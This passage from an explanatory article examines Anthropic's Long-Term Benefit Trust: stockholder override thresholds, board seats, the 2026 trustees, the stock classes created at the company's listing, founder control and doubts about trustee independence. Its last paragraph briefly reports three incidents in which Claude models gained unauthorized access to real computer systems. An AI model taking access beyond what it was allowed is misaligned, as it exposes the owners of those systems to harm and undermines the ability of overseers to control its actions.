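| End of 2025 | 3 of 5 | 2 (Kreps and Hastings) |

At the end of 2025 the other three directors were Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital and the Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors elected one director and holders of ordinary voting shares elected another. If the board still had five seats, then one of the Amodeis, probably Daniela, held a seat that the trustees could have given to someone else. They may have been content to leave her there. By Anthropic's count, directors appointed by the trust became a majority only in 2026.

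### The argument that the trust might be powerless

Shortly before Anthropic announced Kreps's election, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders might be able to overrule the trust whenever they liked. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he pointed out that Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority they would need. If a few investors held most of the shares, they might reach it easily. Even without a vote, trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid upsetting investors. Anthropic had also not published the trust agreement, which sets out those powers. Stein-Perlman suspected that its terms were weak and would embarrass the company.

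He also worried about a provision that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust. He thought they might use it to control the trustees.

The lawyers who designed the trust had explained their reasons for the override in October 2023, seven months before he wrote. They called the trust a modest experiment. Nobody had tried this arrangement before, so they wanted a way to correct it if it went wrong and to protect stockholders from trustees who misused their power. The threshold for an override would rise as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Anthropic had also acknowledged that it was difficult to protect the trust from being dismantled while leaving room to fix mistakes.

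These are good reasons to have an override, but they don't tell outsiders how easily stockholders could use it. Stein-Perlman found some of the answer in June 2024, when he obtained the company's founding legal document from the state of Delaware. As he reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), there were two ways to get enough stockholder votes to change the trust's rights in that document:

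| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All voting shares counted together, excluding the trust's | 75% | 85% |
| Or separate votes by founders, first-round investors and other voting investors | A majority of each group | 75% of founders, 50% of first-round investors and 75% of the others |

Any such change also needed the support of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a full board of five. Once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have to agree.

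The trust's unfilled board seats weakened this protection in practice. For much of 2024 the board had four members, and Kreps was the only one the trust had elected. If the rule counts only sitting directors, the other three could have made up the required 75% without him, unless the trustees filled their vacant seats first.

Time's reporting addressed another of Stein-Perlman's concerns. Israel said Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not elect directors or help reach the supermajority. The same was true of investors in Anthropic's second funding round, in which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought much of the stock before collapsing. This left the decision with a smaller group that included the founders, and Stein-Perlman could not tell from public records who held the rest of the votes.

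He became less worried after looking further. In a comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he tentatively called the voting thresholds "super reasonable". Someone independent had also told him that the enforcement provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. That is plausible, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees, so someone else must be able to.

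Some readers objected to the word "powerless" from the start. One argued that it would fit only if investors could easily stop the trust from overriding their financial interests, for example with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Stein-Perlman replied that investors still held "an axe over the Trust". Changing the trust takes broad agreement among stockholders, which supports the reader's doubt that investors could easily stop it. But if founders and investors agreed on a change, the trustees might not be able to stop them.

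The trust agreement, which would settle more of this, was still not public in October 2026, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Having found nothing in the current certificate that would let stockholders override the trust, loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the agreement. The agreement's thresholds were probably similar, since Morley and colleagues said that all the main documents used the same amendment process. Anthropic's stock listing changes who can use the override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

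Even without an override, the trust can achieve only so much by electing directors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back five days later under pressure from staff and investors. When Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same could happen there, he said it could not, partly because directors elected by the trust still have legal duties to stockholders, whereas OpenAI's directors had no such duties. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that describes Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's, though it also points to the investors' supermajority.

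Those duties reassured investors, but they also keep trust-elected directors from simply following the trustees' wishes. Still, the trustees can remove the directors they elect, which gives those directors a reason to listen.

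## Chairing the trust in 2026: a board majority, new trustees and Anthropic's stock listing

In April 2026 the trust gained a majority on Anthropic's board for the first time, but it lost it in May when one of its directors resigned. In November Anthropic listed its stock on terms that gave the founders control of almost every other stockholder vote.

### New trustees and directors

On 21 January the trust announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Since then Shah has been the only original trustee still serving. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Anthropic noted that he had also co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models.

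Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, joined the board early in the year. Anthropic's announcement did not say who had chosen him, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trust. On 14 April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He is a physician who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Early in his career he worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis in India, Africa and South America, much the same problems CHAI works on. Anthropic said his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board, with four of seven seats.

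Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops urged it to fill the seat.

Ben Bernanke became a trustee on 9 July. He chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, during the 2008 financial crisis and later won the Nobel Prize in economics. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it said that trustees are paid only for their time and service, and that Bernanke would advise on the company's own economic research.

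Cuéllar had said in January that he would return to Stanford after leaving Carnegie in July. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

On 21 October the trust filled one of its two empty seats with Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He joined Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the fifth seat was still empty on 26 October. By then the trust had gone almost three years without a full set of trustees.

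### Five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its new stock, on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Under the terms in the prospectus, the company has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
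| F | The Founder LLC, a company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warned against adding the trust's power to the Founder LLC's as if they were shares of one vote. The trust elects most of the board but has no say when stockholders vote on other matters. The Founder LLC has a majority in those votes and in elections for the directors the trust doesn't choose.

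A majority of the founders decides how to vote the single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote however much new stock Anthropic issues, so the founders can keep control while owning little of the company. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which gives the seven of them roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2% without reducing the Class F share's vote.

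If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders back a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions and the proposal passes. Other stockholders can decide a general vote only when the founders cannot reach a majority.

### The seven board seats before and after the listing

Commentators that autumn described two different sets of rules. In early October loops wrote about the charter then in force, and expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the listing. Later accounts mostly cover the terms in the prospectus. Reuters had already seen a draft in September, and its report appeared as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The seats compare as follows:

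| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them after it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust (Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and one empty seat) | The trust |
| 2 | Holders of common stock (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | The Founder LLC and Class A holders, voting together |
| 1 | Private investors with voting preferred stock (Yasmin Razavi) | The Founder LLC and Class A holders, voting together |

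The trust kept its four seats. Private investors lost the one seat that only they could fill, and the founders gained the deciding vote on it. Reuters reported that the Amodeis would hold two of the three stockholder-elected seats and that Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

Suppose the board had to decide whether to delay a powerful new model, and the directors elected by the trust wanted to wait while the others wanted to release it. In late April 2026 the vote would have been four to three for delay. After Kreps resigned, it would have been three to three. Under the charter that loops described, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have released the model, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board.

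With all seven seats filled, the vote under the new terms would again be four to three for delay. If the trust's fourth seat stays empty, the outcome depends on whether Anthropic kept the tie-break rule. Directors don't have to vote in these blocs, but the example shows how much the trust gave up by leaving a seat empty for months.

The trustees themselves would not vote on the model. As Popular AI pointed out, Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Beyond its say over directors, the trust mainly gives advice. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops thought the notice was meant to give the trust time to stop such a transfer through its directors.

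Because the independent trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. A Reuters report, carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, said Anthropic had used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its executives, on the board's nominating and governance committee. Most listed companies must reserve that role for independent directors.

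### Overriding the trust, and what happens when founders leave

Mowshowitz believes the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, Class E stock probably exists partly to let them do this, since it gives employees a vote on only a few matters. The founders' 50.1% would not be enough without the employees' votes.

If he is right, the listing changed who can overrule the trust. The founding document that Stein-Perlman obtained in 2024 required broad support from investors as well as founders. The new terms no longer seem to require investors' support, which protects the trust from stockholders who want faster profits. They also leave the power to overrule the trust with the executives whose company it oversees and the staff who work for them. Employees may be a check, because many joined Anthropic for its mission, but their jobs and much of their wealth depend on the company.

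In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an article published on the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote that changing the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. Stokel-Walker discussed the arrangement in the article with Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas.

The founders' power ends with the Class F share, which expires once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed by the others for cause. Ya Libnan's account counts the founders "or their successors", which suggests that founders may be able to pass on their places and prolong the arrangement.

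After Class F ends, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. About a third of the directors will then face election each year, so a hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace most of them. Many companies once used such boards to discourage takeovers. The trust's Class T share has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

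Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust would lose its special Class T stock. According to KSL, even if the stock passed to someone who did not share Anthropic's mission, the company's directors would still have to follow the rules on its public purpose. These rules are the legal duties of a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic had considered insufficient when it created the trust.

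### Secrecy, expertise and independence

The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) noted that critics were still questioning the structure when Bernanke joined in July. Many of their doubts were about secrecy. Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal, whose article appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), wrote on 22 October that the trust could fill the board and block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The company was already seeking investors for the listing.

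Anthropic answered part of this complaint four days later in its prospectus, which explained the classes of stock and the limits of the trust's authority. But before the listing, the trust was party to a private voting agreement, which loops thought might require it to appoint directors in certain ways. Anthropic could easily have settled these doubts by publishing both this agreement and the trust agreement years earlier.

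Mowshowitz complained instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership is evidence for his view. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. Christiano, the last trustee who had, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

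Anthropic said in January that the trust's mix of members reflects how widely AI will affect the world, including global health and international security. That is a good reason to appoint an economist or a national security expert, but it doesn't explain why the trust has had no specialist in AI safety since April 2024, especially when it has had seats to fill. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has useful experience of how a heavily regulated industry tests products that can kill people, but he would still depend on others to judge whether a model is safe.

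Cuéllar's move to Anthropic raised doubts about trustees' independence. Trustees cannot own equity in the company, but he was evidently free to go straight from overseeing it to a senior job there. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to upset management. Nothing public suggests that this influenced Cuéllar, and he gave up his seat, but a waiting period between the two roles would have made his independence more credible. Bernanke's work on Anthropic's economic research is a milder case, since he advises the company's staff while helping to oversee the company.

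Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Shah is the only one of the first trustees still serving.

### Whether anyone can say no

Anthropic told public stockholders in its prospectus that they generally would not be able to affect any stockholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". It also warned that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

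One reply is that buyers knew the terms and that founder control is common. According to Lichtenberg, 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with promising companies may find it easier to demand extra votes, so the figures don't show that founder control caused the gains. They also measure only returns, and the trust exists partly to make Anthropic accept lower returns when safety requires it.

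Frazier was more concerned about decisions inside the company. He had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's rules are clearer, at least on paper. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Using formal power can also backfire. According to the paper that Fortune covered, OpenAI's directors hurt both investors and safety when they fired Altman in 2023. The directors and leading researchers most worried about safety then left. However, an independent review found that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of AI safety, so the episode is weaker evidence about what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous project. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced an open conflict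 over either issue.

### What Shah has said about AI

Shah's traceable public remarks on AI are seven short statements made between 2025 and October 2026, all about people joining or leaving the trust or the board. Most appeared in Anthropic's announcements, and none is an interview or article in which he sets out his views at length.

Shah has spoken several times about national security and relations between countries. Anthropic reported that he pointed to Fontaine's national security background when Fontaine joined the trust in 2025. Shah gave his fullest description of AI's effects in January 2026, when he called the technology "a defining factor in geopolitical competition" that was changing economies, security and the balance of power. He added that governments and institutions were adopting it quickly and that the trust needed leaders who understood these changes.

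Shah also returns often to the subject of institutions. When Bernanke was appointed, Shah said that the institutions built around AI "will matter as much as the technology itself", and that the trust looked for expertise, independence and sound judgment in its members. Bernanke made nearly the same point about institutions in the same announcement, so the theme may have come from Anthropic as much as from Shah. It fits Shah's career, though, which has largely been about how governments and charities put good ideas into practice.

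When Narasimhan joined the board, Shah said the trust's role was to appoint directors who would make sure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission" as it grew. He praised Narasimhan for handling breakthrough science responsibly. He had earlier cited Hastings's commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, and later praised Stubbs's experience of running large scientific collaborations. When Bahl and Robinson left, he credited them with building the trust from the ground up and named the appointments of Kreps and Hastings as part of that work.

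In these seven statements, Shah does not discuss whether AI could cause human extinction or whether companies should slow or pause its development. Anthropic has warned that its technology could kill up to eight billion people. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and its core plan is to use AI to build better AI. Shah does not say whether he agrees, and he does not discuss the founders' voting power, Cuéllar's new job, or the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. He may well have raised such matters with the board in private, since advising it on AI's risks is part of a trustee's job. A chair is also unlikely to air disagreements while welcoming a new colleague.
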